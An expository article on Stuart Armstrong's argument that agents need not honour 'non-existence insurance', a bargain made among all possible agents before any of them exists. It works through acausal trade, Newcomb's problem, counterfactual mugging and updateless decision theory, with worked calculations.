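# Stuart Armstrong's non-existence insurance: deals that agents would have made before they existed

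## Acausal trade and the deal made before existence

Non-existence insurance is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. In it, all the agents that might exist bargain with one another before any of them knows which ones will. Each would have reason to agree that whoever comes to exist will work for everybody's goals, including those of agents who never exist. Each agent thereby agrees to work for others' goals if it exists, in exchange for having its own goals served if it doesn't. In *Acausal trade*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017) asked whether an agent that finds itself existing should keep to such a bargain. He answered that it need not, since an agent that already exists can no longer gain anything from the insurance.

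A bargain of this kind is a pre-existence deal. When it includes every possible agent, all the agents that do exist pursue one joint goal, which Armstrong calls universal utility. He bases the deal on "a universal prior of possible agent values". A prior is the set of probabilities one assigns before looking at any evidence, so an agent that honours the deal has to disregard the fact that it exists. Others considered universal bargains before and after Armstrong, who came to the idea through a narrower one, acausal trade.

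### Trade between closed rooms

In acausal trade, two agents cooperate although neither can affect or contact the other. Each serves the other's goals because it reasons that the other does the same. Armstrong opened his series on the subject in May 2017 with *Acausal trade: Introduction*, which contains a simple model with N rooms. The agent in room i exists with probability pᵢ and tries to maximise a utility function uᵢ, which assigns each state of the world a number according to how much the agent wants it. An agent can act only in its own room, where it may give up some of its own uᵢ to raise another agent's uⱼ. The agents may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want.

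Such agents can still have something to offer each other. The LessWrong wiki article *Acausal Trade* (2025) gives a toy case in which one agent values time above all other resources and another values space. If the first agent finds itself somewhere with plenty of space but little time, it can do almost nothing for itself but a lot for the second. Both expect to do better if each uses surroundings that don't suit its own goals to benefit the other.

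Prediction takes the place of a contract. The wiki article lists several ways one agent might predict another. They might know each other's source code, or know that they share a design, so that each can treat its own reasoning as a rough simulation of the other's. They might simulate each other outright. It may even be enough to know that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain utility function. If an agent plans to back out after its partner commits, a good enough predictor will foresee this and give nothing.

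Some writers doubt that acausal trade is feasible in practice. *Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades?* (2026), a LessWrong post, objects that the supposed partners know nothing specific about each other. Each knows only what it can deduce about the universe in general, and would have to consider more entities than there are atoms in the visible universe. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, thinks that trade by mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. Both points are relevant to how an agent could learn the pᵢ and the uⱼ. Armstrong's model assumes that the agent has reasonable estimates of them, and his question about the pre-existence deal arises even then.

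To simplify further, Armstrong kept N finite and called a deal fair when both sides gain the same amount. He also set aside trade before existence and "Rawlsian veils of ignorance", a reference to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who in it they would be. In the introductory model, an agent that maximises uᵢ has no responsibility towards uⱼ merely because it could have been a uⱼ maximiser. Armstrong warned that a different assumption here could radically alter acausal trade, and might reduce it to maximising a single universal utility function. A later post in the series, from June 2017, considers the trade before existence that he had set aside.

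### Newcomb's problem and the decision rules

Whether an agent in a closed room has any reason to give depends on how it makes decisions. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

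Agents who take one box receive $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for agents who take both. But the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the boxes contain. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects, and so takes both. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes this rule as choosing the act a that maximises E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to a. Under the older evidential decision theory, an agent instead maximises E(U | A = a), the expected utility among agents who in fact do a, and so takes one box.

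Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, also favours taking one box, but for a different reason. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure, and chooses as if it were setting that output wherever the procedure runs or someone predicts it, including in the predictor's model of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two psychological twins in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT agents defect because neither can influence the other, so each gets $1,000. FDT agents reason that their twin will reach the same conclusion they do, so they cooperate and each gets $1,000,000. Acausal trade extends this reasoning to agents who are not twins and who want different things.

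Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem without a consensus, and defends CDT. He argues for taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns, but says that CDT itself favours one box when the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts, because the participant cannot tell whether they are the simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a halfway position, in which a causal decision theorist can think it rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction, yet irrational to take only one box. Armstrong holds that CDT gets Newcomb's problem wrong, so his rejection of the pre-existence deal cannot rest on CDT. It has to work for agents who would take one box and who would trade with a stranger in another room.

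### Counterfactual mugging

The puzzle closest to the pre-existence deal is counterfactual mugging (Nesov, 2009). Omega, a reliable and truthful predictor, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will not meet Omega again, and you knew nothing about the game until the coin had landed, so you had no chance to commit to paying beforehand.

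A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, but paying after the toss costs $100 and brings in nothing. Newcomb's problem differs because the agent chooses before learning what is in the opaque box.

An updateless agent pays in the mugging because it picks the policy that looks best from an earlier or less informed standpoint and keeps to it after learning more. The idea goes back to Dai (2009), whose *Towards a New Decision Theory* models the mugging as a short program. One branch runs the agent's decision algorithm, and the other runs Omega's prediction of that algorithm. Starting with $100, an agent that pays ends with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses ends with $100 in both branches. Dai's agent still counts the branch it has learnt it is not in, so it compares the two averages and pays. LessWrong's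 wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the general rule, which is to choose the policy, or mapping from observations to actions, that scores highest by the agent's prior beliefs.

FDT concerns where a decision takes effect, and updatelessness concerns which beliefs an agent uses to judge it. The pre-existence deal needs both. The chance event in this deal is whether the agent comes to exist, and any agent that has to keep its side of the deal already knows that it exists.

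### The double decrease

Armstrong's numerical example of ordinary acausal trade is the basis for calculating how much an agent would give under the insurance. Two agents, A₁ and A₂, each exist with probability q, independently of each other. Helping the other agent gets harder the more one has already helped. Once A₁ has raised u₂ by x, it gives up x per unit for a further small increase, so raising u₂ from 0 to x takes a total sacrifice of ∫₀ˣ t dt = x²/2. The same applies to A₂ when it raises u₁.

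If both agents certainly exist, each raises the other's utility by 1 and gives up 1/2 of its own, for a net gain of 1/2. If q is below 1, A₁ knows that it exists but assigns only probability q to A₂'s existence. If both settle on the same amount x, A₁ expects to receive qx and gives up x²/2. Its expected gain, qx − x²/2, is largest at x = q, where the marginal loss from giving more help equals the probability that A₂ exists to return it. Each agent that exists therefore gives q and expects to gain q² − q²/2 = q²/2.

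When q falls from 1 to 0.5, this gain drops from 0.5 to 0.125, a quarter of what it was. This happens because the partner is half as likely to exist and each agent responds by offering half as much. Armstrong called this the double decrease. Treutlein reproduced it in a bargaining model in which utility grows with the square root of the resources spent. He also found that when utility instead grows with the logarithm of resources, and resources are very large, the gains shrink roughly in proportion to the probability. The figures below also depend on the cost curve.

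### The premium and the payout

Suppose now that A₁ and A₂ could fix x before either knew whether it would exist. The calculation that follows is not Armstrong's own, but it uses his cost model. Consider how A₁'s values fare. With probability q, A₂ exists and raises u₁ by x, whether or not A₁ is there. With probability q, A₁ exists and pays x²/2. The ex ante expectation is

qx − qx²/2 = q(x − x²/2),

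which is largest at x = 1, whatever the value of q. In ordinary trade an agent discounts the help it may receive, because the partner may not exist, but it does not discount the cost, because it already knows that it is there to pay. Before existence the same discount applies to both sides and drops out. An agent that simply maximised u₁ + u₂, the universal utility of this two-agent world, would also choose x = 1. That is no accident. Treutlein proves that cooperators can reach an outcome which nobody could improve on without hurting somebody else only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities.

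An agent that exists and keeps to the deal pays 1/2 and receives 1 with probability q, so it expects q − 1/2. Ordinary trade would have given it q²/2. The difference is the premium:

q²/2 − (q − 1/2) = (1 − q)²/2.

An agent that does not exist pays nothing. In ordinary trade A₂, if it existed, would have raised u₁ by q without knowing that A₁ was missing, which is worth q² in expectation. Under the deal A₂ raises u₁ by 1, which is worth q. The payout is the improvement, q − q² = q(1 − q). Weighting the payout by the chance of not existing and the premium by the chance of existing gives the net gain ex ante:

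(1 − q) × q(1 − q) − q × (1 − q)²/2 = (q/2)(1 − q)².

| q | Existing agent's gain, ordinary trade | Existing agent's gain, pre-existence deal | Premium | Payout | Net gain ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | −0.4 | 0.405 | 0.09 | 0.0405 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.0045 |

The net gain is positive for every q between 0 and 1, and peaks at about 0.074 when q is one third. Before existence, the expected payout is twice the expected premium at every value of q. These terms are more generous than those of a commercial insurer, which has to collect more than it pays out.

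For an agent that already exists, the same deal looks much worse. It always does better under ordinary acausal trade. When q is below 0.5, it would do better with no trade at all, since q − 1/2 is negative. At q = 0.1, it expects to lose 0.4 by keeping the deal. A deal with all possible agents would make this worse if the losses from helping different agents add up. With 101 possible agents, each existing with probability 0.1, an existing agent would lose 50 by helping the other hundred and expect to gain 10 in return.

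The two agents' chances of existing need not be independent. Suppose that exactly one of them will exist, with even odds. The one that exists knows it has no partner, so ordinary trade is impossible. The best pre-existence deal, now purely insurance, still sets x = 1. The existing agent bears a cost of 0.5 and gets nothing, while the absent agent's values gain 1. The ex ante net gain is 0.25, four times the figure for independent agents at q = 0.5.

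### What the numbers assume

Non-existence insurance depends mainly on the idea that others can serve a utility function whose owner never exists. Armstrong's definition allows this because his utilities are functions of the state of the world. If A₁ would have wanted ancient forests to survive, A₂ can protect a forest whether or not A₁ exists. Human values often reach beyond their owner's life, and the wiki article on acausal trade gives the example of people who wish that the long dead had not suffered. But if A₁ would have cared only about its own pleasure, nobody can do anything for it in a world without A₁. The ex ante expectation then becomes q(qx − x²/2), which is largest at x = q. This is the same result as in the ordinary trade, so the insurance adds nothing for agents with such values.

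The calculation also uses the same prior for both agents. Suppose instead that each believes it will exist with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3. At x = 1, each expects to receive 0.3 and give up 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, so both refuse a deal that two agents with a shared q would accept. Treutlein also relies on a common prior, and cautions that without it the gains from trade might shrink further or the whole analysis might break down. The requirement is hard to meet for a bargain among all possible agents, because they would need to agree on a probability for every set of values that anyone could have.

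Finally, the sum u₁ + u₂ treats one unit of u₁ as worth one unit of u₂. An agent's preferences do not fix the scale of its utility function, since doubling every number in u₂ leaves A₂'s preferences unchanged. If the joint goal were u₁ + 2u₂ instead, A₁ would give up 2 units of u₁ to raise u₂ by 2, while A₂ would raise u₁ by only 1/2. If the two agents were equally likely to exist, A₁ would lose by this deal even ex ante. Armstrong avoided this problem by fixing a scale for each agent at the start. Treutlein argues against setting the weights by a general rule for rescaling utilities, because such rules can leave some parties worse off than they would be with no agreement. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution instead, which in its simplest form maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal.

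## Armstrong's argument that the insurance always comes too late

If an agent could accept the pre-existence deal before knowing whether it would exist, it would have good reason to do so. In his post of 2 June 2017, Armstrong objects that no agent is ever in that position. The case for the deal looks like the case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where an agent does better by changing how it decides. He thinks the likeness is superficial. An agent has reason to change, on his view, only if it gains by the change from where it now stands. This test is the profit argument, and he applies it in five steps:

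1. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem gains by changing how it decides.
2. An agent that expects counterfactual muggings gains by becoming one that pays.
3. An agent that first thinks of the mugging after learning that the coin fell tails gains nothing by becoming one that pays.
4. An agent cannot change itself before it exists.
5. So an agent that learns it might have been born with other values gains nothing by serving those values.

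### Changing in time

The gain from changing early can be large. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives figures for a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. If she is right 99% of the time, a CDT agent averages $11,000, the same as in the ordinary version. An agent that bound itself beforehand to take only the second box whenever it was full would average 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. A CDT agent would accept the binding, because this would cause the predictor to change her prediction.

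*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a blackmail case with a similar incentive. A researcher can predict an artificial stock trader from its source code. He has a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million, and the trader could stop it only by paying him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the trader will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays because $100 million is less than $150 million, so the researcher releases it. A CDT agent that foresaw this would gain by turning itself into an agent that refuses, as long as it did so before he read its code.

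Timing matters because a CDT agent regards any prediction already made as fixed. Armstrong calls its way of changing itself "clunky". After the change, it takes one box if Omega predicts its choice after learning of the change, but both boxes if Omega made the prediction earlier. An agent that understood correlations as an FDT agent does would see that even an old prediction matches how it decides. If it had somehow started out with a CDT-like way of choosing, it would replace this at once and take one box in every Newcomb problem.

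An agent that expects counterfactual muggings has the same kind of reason to become one that pays. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $4,950 on average, and a contract can ensure that it does pay. *Counterfactual Mugging* gives the example of an agreement with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega. If the coin lands tails, even a CDT agent will then pay the $100 to avoid losing $1,000.

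Whether to make such a change early depends on whom the agent expects to meet. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, an agent that would pay expects $4,950 × (1 − p), and one that would refuse expects $10,000 × p. Becoming an agent that pays is therefore profitable only if p is below about 0.33. Another commenter replied that No-mega hardly matters once Omega has appeared. That is a fair answer for someone facing Omega, but the profit argument for changing early concerns an agent that has met neither.

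### Learning the result first

Armstrong next considers an agent that has never thought about the mugging until Omega announces that the coin came up tails. It understands correlations as an FDT agent does, but it still picks the act that is best given everything it knows. With time to prepare, it would have turned itself into a full FDT agent and paid. Now the correlation between its choice and Omega's prediction no longer benefits it, because the prediction would have earned it money only on heads. In Armstrong's words, the agent "lucked out", and it has no reason to pay now.

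According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, FDT as first defined combines updatelessness with a different notion of causality. Armstrong's unprepared agent has the new notion of causality but still updates on its observations. It takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem anyway, because it hasn't seen what is in the opaque box. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in a 2018 critique, a full FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million in a transparent box, because it treats what it sees there as irrelevant.

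To show why an agent should use what it knows, Armstrong replaces the coin toss with a multiplication. Omega now says that it is asking for $100 because 17×19 = 323. Until the agent does the multiplication, it is unsure whether the claim is true. This is logical uncertainty, which reasoning alone can remove. If the agent gave the claim even odds, a commitment to pay would look worth $4,950, as it does before a coin toss. Armstrong thinks the agent clearly should work out the answer before deciding whether to commit. He adds that the same goes for ordinary facts that are easy to check, such as facts about your favourite books that you could recall with a little thought.

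The example is persuasive, but it does not prove the point. While the agent is still uncertain, it would calculate that a plan to check and then refuse earns nothing, because Omega rewards only those who would pay. The example may also appeal partly because it uses arithmetic. Unlike the result of a coin toss, 17×19 could not have been anything but 323, so there is no possible world in which the agent collects the $10,000. The questions about books don't have this problem, since you might have had other favourites, but it is also less obvious there that checking first is best.

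Perhaps few agents are as unprepared as the one Armstrong describes. Commenters on *Precommitting to paying Omega*, a LessWrong post from March 2009, discuss a general rule that an agent could adopt before hearing of Omega. The rule is to take any action your past self would have committed to, given perfect knowledge and your current preferences. An agent that had adopted it would pay in muggings it had never imagined. So an agent can lack any reason to pay only if it missed the chance both to adopt a general rule and to prepare for this particular mugging. Armstrong accepts that his argument works only for an agent that has not yet fully changed its decision theory. He thinks a reasonable agent will have done so early, unless it did not yet exist.

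### No moment before existence

Suppose Omega tells you there was a 50-50 chance you would have been born as someone else, with values V′ instead of your values V. Armstrong asks whether you have any reason to serve V′, and says the profit argument gives you none. He describes V′ as "radically different and stupid", though the argument would be the same if V′ were merely different.

Omega has not said what the other person would have done for you. For this to be a deal, we have to assume that they would have served V if you would serve V′. The situation then matches the earlier case in which exactly one of two agents will exist. The deal may have been good for V before either of you existed, but at every moment of your life, keeping it only reduces V. V would have gained only if the other person had been born instead, and you know that this did not happen.

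An agent also can't avoid the problem by modifying itself as soon as it exists. A comment on the 2024 LessWrong post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes self-modification as becoming updateless with respect to the prior you have at that moment. Even in its first instant, an agent that knows it exists gives its own existence probability 1. If it became updateless then, it would pay in later muggings but still refuse the pre-existence deal.

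Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating a person at different times as separate decision-makers. Your earlier self can bind your later self if it has some real means of doing so, but its intentions alone do not oblige you to act on them. He grants that you may benefit from convincing yourself in advance to be updateless, but argues that this cannot justify being updateless about your own existence, because no earlier self "floated around in a void before knowing whether they'd exist". *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a more sympathetic account of updateless behaviour, as something like cooperation with your past self, but a newly created agent has no past self to cooperate with.

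An agent that already exists but hasn't yet worked out what it values might still find the deal attractive if it gave even odds to having V or V′. But it can find out its own values by reflection, much like the answers about favourite books. By Armstrong's reasoning about 17×19, it should find out what they are before committing itself.

### Simulation and prediction

Armstrong says the parties could have reached a deal in time if someone had simulated both possible people before either was born and the two simulations had negotiated. Your simulation would benefit from agreeing because it would not yet know which person was going to exist. You do know, so agreeing would not benefit you, but it might if you were unsure whether you were the simulation.

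*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, another LessWrong post, applies this kind of uncertainty to counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega runs a simulation only when the coin lands heads, and an agent who hears the request for $100 thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the simulation. Paying causes Omega to reward the agent's real counterpart if the agent is simulated, and costs the agent $100 if it is real. With a reward of $1,000,000, paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950, while refusing is worth nothing. At the original stakes of $10,000, paying is worth $4,950, exactly what a policy of paying is worth before the toss. A CDT agent would therefore pay without being updateless. This works only if the simulation cares about its real counterpart's money instead of its own, which the post acknowledges may be a weak point. A simulation that took part in the pre-existence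 deal would likewise have to care about the world outside it.

Omega might instead predict you without simulating you, perhaps by studying your character. Then nobody with your values exists to profit when Omega makes the prediction, and you have no reason to wonder whether you are the prediction. Armstrong had earlier held that an agent should choose the same way whether it is simulated or predicted, and had used this to argue against CDT and some forms of updateless decision theory. In the 2017 post he says he now thinks that argument is wrong.

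The distinction is less secure than Armstrong suggests. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator. If the predictor could not follow some process inside the agent, the agent could use that process to make choices that defeat the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) raises the possibility that an agent should identify with a prediction of itself even when the predictor has not literally simulated it. Either idea would restore some of Armstrong's earlier view, but it would do little to support a deal among all possible agents, because that deal has no predictor. Each party only reasons about which values an agent might have, so an agent would need some other reason to suspect that it was a simulation or a prediction.

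### Enforcement and other worlds

Armstrong allows two further exceptions. In one, a large network of agents has committed itself to universal utility and to enforcing it, which could make it profitable for another agent to go along with them. That agent would be responding to what others might do to it now, so its compliance would not be evidence against the profit argument.

The other exception is modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are real. If there are worlds in which you never existed, and you care about what happens in them, you have reason to trade with the agents there. Armstrong says this is ordinary acausal trade, since he sees no philosophical difference between other worlds and causally disconnected parts of our own. Likewise, in the previous section's two-agent model, if every possible agent exists, q is 1, the premium falls to zero, and ordinary trade already produces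 everything the insurance would. *Counterfactual Mugging* rules out a similar exception by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of quantum branches, so hardly anyone in other branches receives the $10,000.

Armstrong also considers whether an ideal FDT agent ought to accept the deal for some more abstract reason. Even then, he says, an FDT agent that had not accepted it would never want to change its mind, because it would not profit from doing so. He adds that humans are not idealised FDT agents, so neither they nor the agents they build need to accept the deal. This last step is weak on its own, since people also make mistakes in arithmetic and should still get their sums right. It is more convincing alongside the profit argument, because the people who build an agent already exist and would lose, by their own values, if it served everyone else's.

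### A possible option

In the post that closes his series, Armstrong is milder about pre-existence deals and calls them "a possible option". According to the dates listed with his introduction, that post is from 16 May 2017, more than two weeks before the post on insurance, so this was not a later change of mind. He mentions three of many difficulties there, including that agents gain nothing at the moment they accept, which is a more tentative form of the profit argument, and that they need a common prior.

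The third difficulty concerns agents that could not possibly exist. Someone who knows little enough may assign some probability to an agent whose description contains a hidden contradiction, just as someone who has not done the multiplication may doubt that 17×19 is 323. Finding the contradiction could take a lot of work, so Armstrong asks how much effort the parties must make to avoid dealing with such agents. If they make too little, they will give up some of what they want for an agent that could never have done the same for them.

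The profit argument shows that, leaving aside the exceptions, an existing agent never serves its own values better by accepting the deal. To conclude that the agent has no reason to accept, Armstrong must also assume that only a gain from its current position could be a reason. DiGiovanni defends this assumption. He sees no independent justification for judging success from any standpoint except the agent's own, and thinks that appealing to the policy that looked best under an earlier prior begs the question. A defender of updateless reasoning could reply that counting only present gains begs the question too. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* allows the earlier point from which one judges a policy to be purely hypothetical. By that standard, it would not matter that the agent never had a chance to accept the deal before it existed.

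## Whether updateless reasoning requires honouring the deal

An updateless agent judges its policy by a prior, so it may have reason to honour the pre-existence deal even though it can no longer gain by doing so. That depends on whether the prior treats the agent's own existence as uncertain, and on how much else the agent must pretend not to know. Five years before Armstrong's post, Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory, asked in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) how far such pretended ignorance should go.

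### Paperclips and staples

In Dai's problem, an agent wakes up wanting only to maximise the number of paperclips. Omega says that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so it has made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples and put the agent in charge. Had the digit been even, Omega would have made a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples and put a staples maximiser in charge. The agent checks that the digit is odd, and it is. A staples maximiser then asks for control of the universe, because before they knew the digit, the two would have agreed to swap.

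If the agent thought the two possibilities for the digit were equally likely, it would value the swap at 0.5 × 10²⁰ = 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips, ten billion times the 5 × 10⁹ it would expect without the swap. Once it knows the digit, it loses 10¹⁰ paperclips by swapping and gains none. The staples maximiser exists but has nothing to give in return, so the agent is in much the same position as one that has to honour a pre-existence deal.

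Dai leaves open who is right. If the staples maximiser is right, agents should apparently keep deals they would have made without knowing things they now know, and Dai asks how far this goes. Should they keep deals they would have made without knowing that 1+1=2? If the staples maximiser is wrong, he asks whether the agent should also refuse to swap before it knows the digit. Armstrong's advice about 17×19 would be to work out the digit first, but an agent that has to choose before it can finish the calculation can't do that. In Dai's practical example, two people building an AI together could fix the weights on their goals now, or let the AI set the weights by a bargaining formula once it knows how well it can serve each of them.

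One commenter argued that a good decision theory always does what it would have precommitted to doing. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) sets out the reasoning. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will face a counterfactual mugging over the parity of a digit the AI cannot yet compute. The program will have time to compute the digit, but the AI must decide now whether the program will pay. Having it pay amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit has one parity and loses $100 if it has the other, which is worth $4,950 at even odds. The AI therefore writes a program that pays even when it has proof that the digit has the losing parity. The post calls this conclusion startling, since to the program it looks like a request to pay because 2+2=4.

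Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, disagreed. He thought agents coordinate using the knowledge they share when they choose, whatever they knew earlier. Both maximisers know the digit, so on his view the paperclip maximiser can use it and keep the universe. Dai asked what such an agent should do if, before it knew the digit, Omega offered to replace it with an agent that would later hand over control. Accepting looks ten billion times better than refusing. Nesov conceded that he was confused, returned to his first view, and then gave it up again. Dai said he was in a similar state.

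Nesov's view wouldn't help Armstrong much in any case, because Nesov treats coins differently from digits. A digit of pi determines which worlds are possible, while an agent who sees a coin land learns only which of two possible worlds it is in. In a mugging with a coin, he thinks the agents on both sides should set aside that one piece of knowledge and choose a strategy together. The 50-50 chance that you would have been born with values V′ is like a coin in this way. Someone who agreed with Nesov could keep control of the paperclip universe and still serve V′.

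### Who receives the gain

Updateless reasoning sometimes benefits the agent that uses it. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski calls a case all-upside if updateless reasoning helps the agent in the situation it is in, and mixed-upside if the gains go to other possible selves that it no longer believes in. His all-upside example is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. If it does so and then treats the prediction as fixed, it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent would have done better to ignore the prediction.

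The ordinary Newcomb problem is also all-upside, since an agent that takes one box can expect to find the million in it. Ordinary acausal trade is too, because an existing agent expects to gain from it. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside because the $10,000 goes to the agent's counterpart on heads. The V′ case is more extreme because, if the other person had been born, their help would have gone to the values V in a world with no version of you in it.

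A pre-existence deal can combine both kinds of gain. In the two-agent model with q = 0.9, an existing agent still gains overall, and only the small premium benefits worlds where that agent doesn't exist. With q = 0.1, an existing agent loses overall.

Demski notes that a decision theory can handle the all-upside cases without paying in the mixed-upside ones. Armstrong's unprepared agent behaves roughly like this. Demski also calls the claim of higher expected value in mixed-upside cases "quite subjective", because it depends entirely on the prior. This dependence is a bigger problem for the pre-existence deal, whose parties may not share a prior, than for a mugging with a fair coin.

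### Agents that would not change themselves

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* replied that agents have no choice about the mixed-upside cases. If someone offers today to turn an agent into one that will pay in tomorrow's mugging, the agent maximises its expected utility by accepting. A decision rule has reflective consistency if it never recommends replacing itself with another rule. The commenter thought that reflective consistency therefore requires full updatelessness, and that studying other rules is a waste of time because an AI won't keep them for long.

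This argument is strong for an agent that exists the day before the mugging. But no agent exists before its own creation, so none can accept such an offer about the pre-existence deal while it would still benefit from doing so.

In the earlier case, where exactly one of two agents will exist, with even odds, the existing agent loses 0.5 by honouring the deal, which is worth 0.25 ex ante. One kind of updateless agent has a prior that gives its own existence a probability of 0.5, and never updates on the fact that it exists. If it expects its counterpart to reason the same way, it values honouring the deal at 0.25 and ignoring it at 0. Another kind starts out certain that it exists and is updateless only about what it learns later. It values honouring the deal at −0.5 and ignoring it at 0. Neither kind wants to become the other, and both would pay in later muggings, so reflective consistency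 doesn't settle which kind of agent to be.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove a more general result in *Understanding Trust*. Their agent chooses a whole policy π, a mapping from observations to actions, to maximise Eₚ(u | π), its expected utility under the prior p if it follows π. They assume that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification is then exactly as good as one that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Since the proof works for any p, it covers both kinds of agent.

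The assumption about outward behaviour may be too strong. A commenter on Demski's earlier essay *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* pointed out that a decision to bring about a later choice can be correlated with different things than the choice itself. A human who programs an AI to take some action probably decides much as other humans would, while the AI, deciding for itself a thousand years later, might decide more like other superintelligences. If so, some updateless agents would want to modify themselves after all, which would further weaken the argument from reflective consistency.

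Even an agent that is updateless about its own existence needs a reason to think the other agent would have kept the deal. If it expected the other to refuse, it would value honouring the deal at −0.25 and refuse too. Demski and colleagues describe a similar problem for a single agent that presses a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it chooses each press separately and believes it probably pressed red the first time, it presses red again. Choosing one policy for both presses solves this, but no single agent chooses the policy for all the possible agents, who have different values.

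### A mugging that pays both ways

A symmetric version of counterfactual mugging makes a better case for paying. Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who would always pay gains $9,900 either way, while someone who would always refuse gets nothing.

Here the profit argument can favour paying even after you have seen the coin, because you gain the $9,900 in the actual world. The argument still requires your choice on heads to match what you would have chosen on tails. If you pay on heads but would have refused on tails, you lose $100.

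The V′ case lacks this source of gain, because nobody in the actual world rewards you for what the other person would have done. Omega could change that by promising to raise V by 1 if the other person would have served V. If you then gave up 0.5 to serve V′, you would gain 0.5 overall, the same as each agent gains from ordinary trade when both certainly exist. That reward would give you a reason to help without a deal made before you existed.

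### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong had been developing a theory for agents whose existence is itself evidence since at least 2011. He set it out again in September 2017, three months after his post on insurance, in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. In one of his examples, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads, or two identical people in separate rooms on tails. Each can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 on tails. Suppose they all care only about the same impersonal cause. If they buy, the cause loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails, for an expected gain of

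½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2.

They should therefore buy at any price below £2/3.

If the people in the coupon case had shared an earlier self, it could have committed them to this rule. They had none, but Armstrong argues that they should choose as if they had, because how a decision problem came about is irrelevant. This seems to conflict with his post on insurance, where the lack of an earlier self was decisive. But the people in the coupon case share a goal, so an imagined earlier self would know what to aim for, whereas V and V′ are different goals. Armstrong's principle that agents can commit their future selves also excludes selves with different preferences.

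For agents that are not identical, Armstrong introduces self-confirming linkings. A linking restricts the joint decisions two agents could reach, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads both to make it true. For instance, if two prisoners believe they will make the same choice, both cooperate. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts such a linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility using probabilities that take no account of its own existence.

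Taken literally, Armstrong's theory seems to support the deal that he rejected in his post on insurance. If exactly one of two possible agents will exist, and both believe that they would choose alike, each values honouring the deal at 0.25 and ignoring it at 0. Both would therefore honour it, which confirms their belief that they choose alike. But Armstrong claims only that following his theory allows certain gains, not that the theory is ideal. He says that a common ancestor would want its descendants to accept every means of cooperating with each other, but the parties to a pre-existence deal have no common ancestor. He also doubts, in a footnote, that a Rawlsian veil of ignorance can extend to "not knowing one's own existence".

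Selfish agents have even less use for the insurance. Armstrong distinguishes a physically selfish agent, which places no value on a world where an identical copy exists in its place, from a psychologically selfish one, which values whichever copy exists. The first would buy the coupon below £2/3, and the second below £1/2. Nobody can insure a physically selfish agent against its own absence. A psychologically selfish agent might care about an identical replacement, but an agent with values V′ would not be identical to it.

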